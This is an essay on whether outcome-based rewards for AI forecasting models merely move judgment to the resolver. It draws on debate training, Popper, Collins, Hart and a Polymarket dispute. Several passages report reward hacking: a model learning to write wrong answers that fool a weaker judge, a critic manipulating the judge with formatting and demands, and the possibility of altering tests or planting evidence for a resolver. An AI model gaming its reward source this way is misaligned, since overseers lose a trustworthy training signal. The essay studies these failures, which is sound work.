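# The resolver regress: does rewarding AI by outcomes only move judgment to whoever decides the outcome?

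## How rewards tied to outcomes work, and the objection to them

Some developers train AI systems by rewarding them when their claims turn out true, hoping that a system will then gain nothing by being merely convincing. The resolver regress is the objection that some person or program still has to decide how each claim turned out, and can be wrong or be misled by a bad argument.

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, answers a question, some procedure gives the answer a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. Over many thousands of rounds, the model drifts towards whatever gets high rewards, whether or not its designers wanted that, so the source of the reward matters a great deal. The reward can depend on what a judge believes after reading the system's answer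 or argument (a judge-based reward) or on whether someone or something later records the claim as correct (an outcome-based reward).

### Rewards from a judge

Designers turn to a judge when they have no answer key. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a scheme for tasks too complicated for a human to assess directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the judge only has to follow the exchange. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a simple classifier that saw six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it.

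Later versions tie the reward to how confident the judge is. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a setup in which a judge who is 75% confident in answer A gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge and sampled its verdict eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the debater defending a solution, that debater received a reward of 0.75 and its critic received 0.25.

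Neither rule contains a term for whether the answer is correct, so truth affects the reward only through the judge's belief. Training favours truth if true claims are easier to defend than false ones, but where a false claim can look just as good, it favours looking good. For example, the system prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective" and that they should use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric and never concede.

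Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured what happens under this pressure. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as judge, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. When the model had no opponent, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the problem.

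Adding a critic raised peak accuracy on problems outside the training set from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy held up through many more rounds of training. But the critic also learned to sway the judge with bold type, capital letters and demands that it find a catastrophic flaw. In preliminary runs without a word limit on critiques, accuracy collapsed. Human judges do better, but they still make mistakes. In a months-long study described in the talk, people debated questions about stories the judges had not read, and the judges settled confidently on the wrong answer in 6% or 7% of cases.

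### Rewards from an outcome

Kenton and colleagues also trained the same model without a judge. A program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. How well the solution was written did not affect the reward. Accuracy peaked at 77.3%. For code, a program similarly runs a set of tests, and the reward depends on whether the code passes. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and the checking program a verifier.

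Most claims about the world have no such checker when someone makes them. Forecasting questions can be checked later, once the outcome is known. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, January 2026) describes a training method based on this idea, with the following steps.

1. An automated pipeline freezes a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generates a yes-or-no question about an event that should be settled later.
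2. The model in training reads only material from before the cutoff, reasons about it, and gives a probability that the event will happen.
3. Time passes and the event happens or fails to happen.
4. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads sources from after the cutoff and declares the result. It is the resolver: the person, group, program or model that declares how a claim turned out. If it cannot settle the matter with high confidence, the pipeline discards the question.
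5. A formula turns the probability and the declared result into a reward, and the algorithm updates the model.

Turtel and colleagues trained their model on 5,120 questions about events that were already over when training began, so they did not have to wait for outcomes. The events took place after the model's own knowledge ended, so it still had to predict them. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions whose outcomes are not yet known. Its system collects forecasts at 8 p.m., looks up the outcomes at 8:30 p.m. the next day, and then updates the model.

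Turtel and colleagues present the passage of time as a source of labels that need no human annotation. They acknowledge that the evidence must still be read to resolve each outcome, and that a language model may do this, just as it may act as a judge. But a judge re-examines the information the forecaster had, along with the forecaster's case, while the resolver in *Future-as-Label* reads later evidence, never sees the forecasts, and does not change during training. Turtel and colleagues conclude that the resolver's mistakes add noise to the reward but give the forecasting model nothing to exploit. Much of the case for outcome-based rewards depends on keeping the resolver separate from the forecaster in this way.

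### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 80% is neither right nor wrong on its own, so the reward has to grade probabilities. A common grade is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the recorded outcome is Yes and 0 if it is No. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket and uses one minus the Brier score as the reward, so that higher is better. In one of its examples, the model gave a 0.20 chance that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. The question resolved No, so the Brier score was 0.04 and the reward was 0.96.

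In an invented example, a model is asked to forecast whether a central bank will cut its policy rate by 30 June. It has good evidence that the chance is 0.8. The table compares three forecasts it might give.

| Forecast | Brier score if the record says Yes | Brier score if the record says No | Average when the chance of Yes is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
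| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the lowest average score, and this holds in general. If the chance of Yes is q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "strictly proper" for a scoring rule that gives the best expected score only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Under such a rule, a model worsens its expected score if it overstates or understates its confidence.

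Turtel and colleagues train their model with a different strictly proper rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the recorded result. A forecast of 0.8 scores −0.22 if the recorded result is Yes and −1.61 if it is No. The model makes four attempts at each question, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the four attempts at the central bank question give 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A recorded Yes makes the reasoning behind 0.8 and 0.9 more likely, and a recorded No does the same for the reasoning behind 0.6 and 0.7.

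This kind of training works, at least by the measure it uses. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, the model's average Brier score fell from 0.247, about what a forecaster would get by always saying 0.5, to 0.179. The trained model also beat a model from the same family that had about seven times as many parameters but lacked this training.

But y in these formulas is what the resolver records. Suppose the central bank announces on 29 June a cut that takes effect on 2 July. A forecast of 0.8 earns a Brier reward of 0.96 if the resolver counts the announcement and 0.36 if it counts the effective date, even though the bank's actions and the quality of the forecast are the same in both cases.

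### Who decides, and when

Someone has to decide several things before that entry exists. The table compares the automated method with Metaculus, where people make most of these decisions.

| Decision | Central bank example | Turtel and colleagues | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Ask about rates, not about "the economy" | An automated pipeline, working from news before the cutoff | Staff and users propose; moderators select |
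| Writing the criteria | Does "cut" mean announced or in force? | The same pipeline | The question's author, with moderators' edits |
| Selecting sources | The bank's website or press reports | The designers, who set the pool of later news and archives | The author; administrators may replace a source that has failed |
| Reading the sources | Does the statement describe a cut? | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Administrators |
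| Declaring the result | Yes, No or unresolvable | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Administrators only |

Models trained on outcomes practise on questions that someone already expected to be able to settle, which leaves out a good deal of the world. Han and colleagues gather roughly 2,000 candidate questions a day from a pool of 72 websites and keep 500. One filtering step uses a language model to remove questions it classifies as impossible to resolve objectively. Afifi and colleagues admit only questions with at least $5,000 of trading and a market price between 10% and 90%.

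Resolution criteria are the written rules for what must happen for a claim to count as true, by when, and according to which sources. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract, and its *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to leave the resolver little discretion, name authoritative sources, and say what happens in borderline cases or if a source disappears. The guidelines also recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock: a clairvoyant given the question should be able to say definitively whether the event happened. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" does poorly on this test because countries now usually fight without declaring war. Even careful drafting leaves some odd cases unclear. One market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be "out of power" counted any event that prevented him from fulfilling his duties, and Astral Codex Ten's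 *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, asked whether being stuck in an elevator for half an hour would count.

Naming a source does not guarantee that anyone consults it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, have a language model write questions from news articles that already contain the answers. Their sample question asks who will become prime minister of Ukraine, and its criteria name an official announcement from the Ukrainian parliament as the source of truth. The recorded answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, came instead from a live blog in *The Guardian*, though the shortcut did no harm in this case. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, similarly found that the agents resolving their questions tended to accept search engine snippets without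 checking whether the criteria allowed those sources.

Instead of declaring Yes or No, a resolver can annul a question, which means declaring that it cannot be resolved, so that it earns no score. Metaculus uses "annul" only when the facts are clear but the question is not, and "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear. Metaculus can also reverse a resolution that later proves mistaken, and its competition rules let it decide the final resolution "at its sole discretion". Bosse and colleagues have three copies of one model resolve each question, and a different model decides when the three disagree. All five annulments among their 1,499 questions came from that tiebreaker.

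Mathematics and code involve the same decisions, but people make most of them before training starts, when they write the reference answers or tests. The remaining work is mechanical. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that even then, an agent might find a way to alter the tests it has to pass. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed provider of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws to exploit unless something in the training process prevents it. They had judges in mind, but the same concern applies to a frozen resolver, since it is also a fixed provider of reward.

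### The objection

An outcome-based reward always depends on a resolver declaring what happened. The resolver has to interpret the criteria and decide which evidence to believe, so a system that can no longer earn reward by persuading a judge might earn it by persuading the resolver. Appointing someone to check the resolver raises the same worry about the checker, which is why the objection is a regress. Does the objection defeat outcome-based rewards or only weaken them, and for which claims?

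## The objection, premise by premise

The objection responds to the view that a system rewarded for outcomes has nobody to persuade, because no argument can change what happened. Turtel and colleagues defend a careful version of this view, concluding that their resolver's mistakes give the forecasting model nothing to exploit. The physicist Richard Feynman gave a bolder version for science when he called experiment "the sole judge of scientific 'truth'", a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes.

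An objector answers that an experiment settles nothing until somebody reads the instrument and decides that it was working. Parts of this answer appear in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's suspicion of fixed providers of reward, and in a similar circle that the sociologist Harry Collins described among physicists in the 1970s. The numbered version below is a reconstruction from such parts.

1. No claim earns a score until a resolver declares how it turned out.
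2. To declare a result, a resolver has to interpret the resolution criteria and the evidence.
3. Whoever or whatever interprets can be persuaded of something false.
4. Checking a resolver takes another resolver, which also has to interpret and can also be persuaded.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. A reward is a number inside a training program, and some person or process has to enter it. If a central bank cuts its rate and nobody records the cut, mortgages may still get cheaper, but the forecasting model does not change. Even rewards that seem to come straight from the world have resolvers. If a robot loses reward whenever it falls over, a sensor has to detect the fall, and an engineer chose the angle that counts as one.

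Premise 2 also holds, though much of the interpreting can happen early. People who write reference answers in mathematics finish interpreting before training starts, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash interprets after the event.

Premise 3 is less secure because it doesn't specify who persuades the resolver. A resolver can misread a press release without anyone trying to mislead it, or a trader with money on the question can give it false information. The forecasting model causes neither mistake. It may learn to predict such mistakes, but its reward can teach it to cause them only if its own behaviour affects the resolver. A program that compares two numbers is even harder to persuade in the ordinary sense, though it may contain a bug that a system can trigger.

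Premise 4 is correct that if a second model rereads the sources and overrules Gemini, someone can ask who checked the second model. But it does not imply that the second model is as unreliable as Gemini, or that a verdict is worthless until someone has checked it. An official who phones the central bank to confirm a date can also make mistakes but is still a better source than a search engine snippet.

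### Three conclusions

People can draw conclusions of very different strength from these premises, and each conclusion depends on something the premises do not contain.

| Conclusion | What it asserts | What it also assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation claim | Outcome-based rewards still contain judgment, which has moved to the resolver | Interpretation counts as judgment, even when people do it before training starts |
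| Parity claim | Outcome-based rewards are no better protected from persuasion than judge-based ones | The system in training can persuade a resolver as easily as it can persuade a judge |
| Defeat claim | Outcome-based rewards cannot train systems towards truth | A fallible resolver's verdicts carry no usable information about what is true |

The relocation claim needs only premises 1 and 2 and a small point about the word "judgment". Turtel and colleagues already grant most of the claim, but it is still useful because it can help a designer find faults. If a model trained on outcomes gives strange forecasts about central banks, the fault may lie in how someone defined "cut".

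The parity claim compares judges with resolvers, but premise 3 makes no such comparison. Suppose a model writes an essay arguing that the bank will cut its rate by 30 June. A judge reads the essay and decides how convincing it is. A resolver ignores the essay, opens the bank's website on 1 July and reads the announcement. Both can be wrong, but the essay can influence only the judge. To influence the resolver, the model would have to get a message to it, plant evidence where it looks or affect the bank's decision. Some systems may be able to do this for some claims. Whether the parity claim holds is therefore partly a question of fact, and the answer can differ between a forecasting model with no internet access and an agent that can write to the files a resolver reads.

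A resolver can make many mistakes without defeating the purpose of outcome-based rewards. Suppose it accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the system receives 1 for an accepted claim and 0 for a rejected one. True claims then earn 0.9 on average and false claims earn 0.2, so training still favours truth. The advantage disappears only if the resolver accepts true and false claims at the same rate.

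Averages can mislead here, however, because a system in training does not pick its false claims at random. If it finds a kind of false claim that this resolver accepts 95% of the time, those claims will earn more reward than true ones. To establish defeat, an objector therefore has to show that the system can find or create such cases, and that they are common enough to outweigh everything else it learns.

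Even if outcome-based rewards were no better protected than judge-based rewards, they would share the same weaknesses but would not be useless. Judge-based rewards can evidently teach a model something true, at least for a time, since the model that Kenton and colleagues trained to convince a judge improved before it learned to fool that judge.

### When a regress does harm

Some of the objection's force comes from premise 4, which seems to open an endless chain of resolvers. Such chains are not always a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last, in which each element leads to the next. Philosophers call a regress vicious if it gives a reason to reject the theory that produces it, and benign if it does not.

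Two of the encyclopedia's examples have the same structure, but only one is a problem. Every natural number has a successor, and the rules of arithmetic guarantee that each successor is a new number, so there are infinitely many numbers, which few people find objectionable. If every event has an earlier event as its cause, the past must also contain infinitely many events. This conflicts with good evidence that time began at the Big Bang, a finite time ago. Infinitely many events could fit into a finite past only if the gaps between them became arbitrarily small, and there is some reason to think that every change takes at least a certain minimum time. The regress of causes is a problem because of what physicists have learned about time, and there is no similar obstacle to an infinity of numbers.

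On one reading, the resolver regress resembles the regress of causes. If another resolver had to confirm every verdict and every confirmation before it counted, a training run would need infinitely many resolvers before it could give any reward. Training runs do give rewards, so this reading doesn't describe any real scheme. Premise 4 is weaker, since it requires only that somebody could always add another check.

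Whether a regress is vicious can also depend on what people wanted from the theory. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a regress that philosophers trace to F. H. Bradley. Suppose a philosopher explains the sentence "The apple is red" by saying that the apple is bound to the property of redness. That explanation is another sentence of the same general kind, so it needs to be explained in the same way, and so does the next one. Someone who finds all such sentences mysterious will never get an answer. But someone who understands them, and only wants to know what makes them true, can point to a single state of affairs, the apple's being red, which makes every sentence in the series true.

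Whether the regress is vicious also depends on what the designer of a training scheme wants. It is vicious for a designer who hopes to remove judgment from the reward, because each added resolver brings more judgment. It is harmless for a designer who wants rewards to go mostly to true claims. All the resolvers in the chain are trying to report the same announcement by the same bank, so this designer can stop at any resolver that is accurate enough, even though more checks are always possible.

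The second designer still has to know that the resolver is accurate. If the only evidence for its accuracy were another resolver's verdict, which rested only on a third's, and so on, the designer would never have a reason to trust any of them. The regress is harmless only where there is evidence of a resolver's accuracy besides another unsupported verdict, such as its record on questions whose answers nobody disputes.

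### Popper on deciding to stop

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that observation can refute a universal law but never prove one. Refuting a law requires what Popper called a basic statement, a report of something that conflicts with the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives its form as "There is an X at Y" and adds that different observers must be able to test it. For example, the statement that a perpetual motion machine exists at a certain place and time would, if true, refute the law of conservation of energy.

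But observers make mistakes, so scientists may want to test the report before they give up the law. Their tests produce more reports, which other scientists can test in turn. Popper saw no natural end to this process, and concluded that testing stops when scientists decide to accept some statement. What they see and hear may cause that decision, but in Popper's view a statement can be justified only by other statements, and by experience "no more than by thumping the table".

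Popper knew this sounded like giving up. The philosopher Jakob Fries had argued that anyone who demands a justification for every statement must choose between dogma, an infinite regress and an appeal to experience. Popper admitted that his account contained some of each, but argued that all three were harmless. Scientists accept basic statements without proof, but they can resume testing whenever someone raises a doubt. The chain of possible tests is endless, but the tests aren't meant to prove anything. Perception leads people to accept statements, but nobody has to treat it as a justification.

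He compared the decision to a jury's verdict. The law determines which question of fact the court puts to the jury, and the court states it as definitely as it can. The jurors follow set rules to reach an answer, which the court treats as a true statement of fact and uses to draw legal consequences. But a verdict is not true merely because the jury has returned it, which is why courts can quash or revise verdicts. A jury gives no reasons, so lawyers can challenge how it reached a verdict but not its reasoning, whereas they can challenge the reasoning in a judge's written decision.

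A resolver's work is similar: the criteria fix the question, and the recorded answer counts as fact unless someone reverses it.

Popper denied that any of this makes testing pointless. His opponents on this point, the conventionalists, thought that scientists choose their general theories by agreement and prefer simple ones. Popper thought that they decide by agreement only which particular reports to accept. Once physicists accept that a certain machine is running in a certain laboratory, logic determines which laws they can keep, whether or not they like the result. A resolver is in the same position if it decides only whether the bank announced a cut by 30 June, and not whether a forecast was wise. A model that gave the cut a 10% chance scores badly when the answer is recorded as Yes, even if the resolver admired its reasoning.

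Popper also thought that scientists should stop at statements that are especially easy to test, because investigators are likely to agree about them, and should carry on testing if they disagree. Forecasting platforms give their question writers similar advice. If scientists could never agree on easily tested statements, Popper thought, science would collapse into a new Babel. He compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the structure, although they have not reached solid ground.

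This answers the defeat claim well, because it describes how people can learn from verdicts that are fallible and a matter of decision. It helps much less against the parity claim, because a model in training adjusts to whatever its resolver has accepted, while a theory tested by Popper's scientists does not adjust to its testers. Physicists can also reopen a question years later, whereas FutureWorld updates its model every day, and correcting the record afterwards does not by itself undo what the model has learned.

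### Weber's detectors and the experimenter's regress

Popper expected observers to agree about statements that are easy to test. Collins studied a case in which observers could not agree on whether anyone had run the test properly.

In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber built the first detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space and time predicted by general relativity. Each detector was a large aluminium bar, hung in a vacuum and shielded from ordinary vibrations, with crystals that turned any shaking into an electrical signal. Weber compared bars in different places because a passing wave should disturb them together. He also compared their signals with a time delay between them, to learn how often noise would produce a match by chance. According to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's seminar slides on Collins's work, Weber claimed in 1969 to have detected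 about seven peaks a day.

That was about 1,000 times the rate physicists expected from Einstein's theory, as the historian and philosopher of physics Allan Franklin explains in Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. Six other groups looked for the waves and found nothing, but this did not settle the matter straight away. Weber criticised all six experiments, and other critics of Weber criticised five of them.

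In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) used this episode to illustrate what he called the experimenter's regress. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, physicists must build a good detector and look. A good detector is one that gives the correct result, but whether it should detect a signal depends on whether the waves are there, which is the question they started with. Repeating the experiment does not help, because running a delicate detector takes skill that nobody can fully write down, and a second team that sees nothing may lack that skill.

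The circle would break if physicists could recognise a good detector without looking at its results. Collins interviewed them and found that they also relied on things like an experimenter's personality and past failures, the prestige of a university and even nationality. Feiten points out a gap in what Collins infers from this, since scientists may use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones exist.

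Not every experiment has this problem. Collins also followed a scientist called Harrison who was trying to build two copies of a type of laser. Harrison struggled to make them work despite having experience and excellent contacts. But nobody disputed what counted as success, because a working laser could vaporise concrete. Collins wrote that in this case "the circle was readily broken".

Collins thought rhetoric broke the regress in Weber's case. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins 1981) argues that the negative results were ambivalent, since a physicist who detected nothing could blame either the absence of gravitational waves or a lack of skill. The physicist Richard Garwin then published the first unambivalent rejection of Weber's claim, and others followed. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no signal would have "sunk without trace".

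Franklin thinks the evidence was enough. His reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, relies heavily on calibration, or checking an instrument against something already known. For example, a physicist can check whether a new spectrometer reproduces the known pattern of light from hydrogen. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis.

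Franklin also notes that the critics exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. They applied Weber's preferred analysis to their own data and still found no waves. Weber admitted that a programming error had produced false matches between his detectors, and he had also reported matches between recordings that were in fact made four hours apart. Physicists had no rule for how many such errors were too many, but Franklin concludes that they made a reasoned judgment.

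Collins answered that calibration works only if everyone accepts that the test pulse resembles a gravitational wave, which Weber could have refused to do. One physicist objected that an electrical pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole bar, and tried to calibrate his own detector with a small rotating bar instead. Weber argued that real waves came in longer pulses than his critics expected, although Franklin notes that the critics had looked for long pulses too. Collins thought calibration closed the debate by limiting the interpretations that physicists were willing to consider. He also complained that Franklin had misread him, and said he had never claimed that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication was impossible.

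Collins and Franklin were partly looking at different evidence. Kinzel, in *Pluralism in Historiography*, notes that Collins used interviews, in which Weber's critics found fault with one another, while Franklin preferred the published record and stressed that the critics all thought Weber was wrong. In their joint chapter, *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016), Franklin and Collins accept that social factors play a part in whether scientific results are accepted. They still disagree about method and about what the people involved intended, but no longer about "deep epistemological principle". *Conflicting expert testimony and the search for gravitational waves* (2009) had already looked for common ground between them and described the dispute as both social and evidential.

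Franklin also calls the gravitational-wave case atypical, because in most experiments nobody seriously doubts that the calibration signal resembles the thing being measured. Most forecasting questions are also easier to settle than Weber's. A resolver who wants to know whether a central bank cut its rate can check with the bank, several newspapers and the market, and can recognise a reliable newspaper without already knowing the answer, so the circle Collins described hardly arises.

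The worry is greater for claims that we can't check independently in that way. A designer might test a resolver on 500 past interest-rate decisions, find that it got them all right, and then use it to decide whether a country is at war or whether a new scientific theory is correct. Collins's objection to calibration applies almost unchanged here, because success on the easy questions supports the verdicts on the hard ones only if the two kinds of question are alike in the ways that matter.

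Physicists kept looking for gravitational waves for another forty years. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, counts about half a dozen further claims of detection before 2015, all fiercely disputed and then rejected. By then the instruments were interferometers, which use laser light to measure tiny changes in the length of their 4-kilometre arms. Organisers sometimes secretly added fake signals to the data so that the scientists could practise. Collins found that even with a planted signal, the scientists relied on assumptions they could not prove by calculation or logic, and had to agree on what the data meant.

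On 14 September 2015 a signal arrived that nobody had planted. Collins saw the scientists' emails that evening and assumed it was another false alarm, but by Thursday morning he had concluded that it was "the real thing". He had long ago stopped trying to prove that the physical world is a social construct. But he held that data cannot settle a question in the short term while some scientists are still willing to argue, and that we do not know whether nature forces our conclusions in the long term. Times Higher Education's *Harry Collins is voting to back scientific values* reports that his book about the detection, *Gravity's Kiss*, discusses the idea that scientists have to agree to stop questioning at some point. Popper had said much the same about basic statements.

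Collins nevertheless kept his method, which he calls methodological relativism. He argues that a sociologist who explains a belief by saying it is true will stop asking how people came to hold it. He therefore looks for an explanation in the fact that no mainstream scientist was doubting the result. Physicists now take the detection for granted, so they can judge whether a detector works by what it finds, which they could not do in Weber's time.

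## What a resolver decides: finding facts, applying rules and filling gaps

Weber and his critics disagreed about what was happening inside an aluminium bar. People who argue over a forecasting question often agree on what happened but disagree about what a word in the criteria means. Both kinds of dispute count as interpretation under premise 2 of the objection, but one is more open to persuasion than the other.

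A resolver may have to find out what happened, apply a clear rule to it, or decide what to record when the rule does not settle the case. The central bank question can involve any of these.

| Task | Central bank example | How the resolver can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | Did the bank announce a cut on 29 June? | It believes a false report |
| Applying a clear rule | The criteria count only cuts in force by 30 June, and this one starts on 2 July | It records Yes anyway |
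| Filling a gap | The criteria do not mention announcements or effective dates | There may be no settled answer for it to miss |

### The official scorer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered an argument similar to the resolver regress in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some lawyers argued that the law is simply whatever the courts say it is, since nobody can overrule the highest court. Hart responded by comparing the law to a game.

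At first the players keep score themselves, using the scoring rule, and sometimes they quarrel. Then they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. The players' opinions about the score no longer have official effect, but the scoring rule is unchanged and the scorer's job is to apply it. A scorer who overlooks a goal has made a mistake, even if the goal never appears in the result.

"The score is whatever the scorer says it is" is true if it means that nobody can overturn the ruling. But the scorer can't follow it as a rule, because it doesn't help them decide whether the ball crossed the line. Hart contrasted an ordinary game, which has a scoring rule, with one he called "scorer's discretion", where the only rule is whatever the scorer chooses to apply and so the scorer cannot be wrong. As Shiner (2011) explains in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Hart accepted that judges have some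 discretion and denied only that it turns law into scorer's discretion.

A ruling can therefore be final without being infallible. In training, the reward always follows the recorded result, so a forecasting model learns to predict the scorer's rulings. If the scorer is trying to apply a rule and mostly succeeds, the best way to predict those rulings is to predict the event. In scorer's discretion, the model can only predict what the scorer will choose. The relocation claim holds for both games, but the defeat claim is plausible only for scorer's discretion.

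Hart also thought that one game could turn into the other. Players can put up with an occasional bad call, but if the scorer ignores the rule often enough and everyone keeps accepting the results, they are no longer playing the original game.

### Where the rules run out

Hart's most famous example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it applies to a bicycle or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of a rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He used the term "open texture" for how general words leave some cases doubtful. People who write rules cannot foresee everything, and they haven't decided what they would want in situations they never imagined. Hart thought judges have a limited discretion to make new law in the penumbra.

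His critic Ronald Dworkin thought the word "discretion" covered several different ideas. Shiner explains them with Dworkin's example of a lieutenant who gives orders to a sergeant. If the order is to take the five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has to use judgment, because experience has no exact measure. But the lieutenant has set a standard, and the sergeant can fail to meet it. Dworkin called this weak discretion. If the order is to pick any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion, because the lieutenant has set no standard. Others can still criticise the sergeant for choosing stupidly or unfairly, but not for disobeying the order.

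Dworkin also called discretion "weak" when no other official can review the decision, which is what Hart meant by a final decision. A platform whose decisions are final can still be bound by its own criteria, but finality is easy to confuse with strong discretion. Metaculus's "sole discretion" over competition questions, for example, might mean that no standard binds it, or only that nobody can appeal.

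Dworkin argued that Hart's theory failed because it gave judges strong discretion whenever no rule settled a case. Shiner replies that Hart's judges have less freedom than a sergeant told to pick any five men, because a court deciding a new kind of case has to take account of its own earlier decisions, and no superior has told it to choose as it pleases. Most resolvers are in a similar position, because earlier rulings and the apparent point of the question can guide them even where the criteria don't settle the answer.

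Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, doubted that even the core was clear. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample, in which some patriots want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, so it should fall in the core, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without asking what it is for. If he was right, the words alone do not show where the core ends, and a resolver has to judge whether there is a gap before filling it.

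Resolvers read questions the way Fuller described. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings on the prediction market Polymarket, they ask what a reasonable participant would have understood when trading opened. If a question asks whether someone ate a sandwich, a hot dog probably does not count, even if it might fit a dictionary definition. The archive also records that when the company MicroStrategy changed its name to Strategy, resolvers treated both names as referring to the same company.

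But a resolver can consult a question's purpose in an easy case without making the answer debatable. For example, people could see that MicroStrategy and Strategy were one company without a theory of interpretation. For a training scheme, it matters more whether careful people with the same evidence would record the same answer than whether they consult the question's purpose.

Hart complained that some of his opponents spent so much time on difficult appeals that they underestimated how often the law is clear. The same caution applies to the three disputes below, which became famous because people could not agree.

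### Strategy's bitcoin sale

On Polymarket, traders buy Yes or No shares that pay $1 if that side wins and nothing otherwise. If someone disputes a result, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA vote on it. One market asked whether MicroStrategy, known for buying and holding bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026* (2026) preserves the wording, which said the market would resolve Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on that date, and No otherwise. The result would be based primarily on information from the company and public records of bitcoin transactions, but credible news reports could also be used.

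Strategy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 1 June, reports that the company sold 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. The figures run to 4 p.m. on 31 May, so the sale took place more than seven hours before the deadline.

Galaxy (2026), a financial firm that held Yes shares, reports that the price of Yes then jumped from 10 cents to about 80, but fell below 1 cent within seconds of a note Polymarket posted at 1 p.m. The note stated that nothing had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation did not qualify. On 3 June the token holders settled the market as No. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) put trading at more than $60 million while the vote was under way, and Galaxy put it at $301 million on 3 June. These totals count every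 trade, so they do not show how much anyone lost.

The two sides agreed about the facts, and another market in the same series, with a deadline of 30 June, resolved Yes without a dispute. The two sides disagreed about whether the company only had to sell by the deadline or the public also had to know about the sale by then. Coin Insider thought the rules had a gap because they did not clearly state whether the proof had to exist before the deadline. Galaxy disagreed, since the rules required only a sale by a certain date. Their disagreement was about whether the rule was clear, which is the kind of judgment that Fuller's objection highlights.

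Galaxy had money at stake, but the wording supports its reading, because the deadline applies to the word "sells". Polymarket had also written a stricter rule before, in a market about a suit that required images "taken and released" within the period. According to the archive of precedents, an event has to happen before the deadline, but the data that confirms it may appear later, within a defined grace period. The best precedent for the No side is the set of markets on presidential executive orders, which resolve No if the official register has not published the order by noon the next day, even if the president signed it in time. But those markets set a specific deadline for publication, and the bitcoin market did not.

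If this reading is right, the token holders misapplied a clear rule, and their ruling was wrong even though it was final. Two traders sued Polymarket in July, alleging that the note changed the market's terms after they had bought their shares (The Block, *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 2026). Their complaint assumes that the ruling could break a rule, since in a game of scorer's discretion they would have no grounds to complain.

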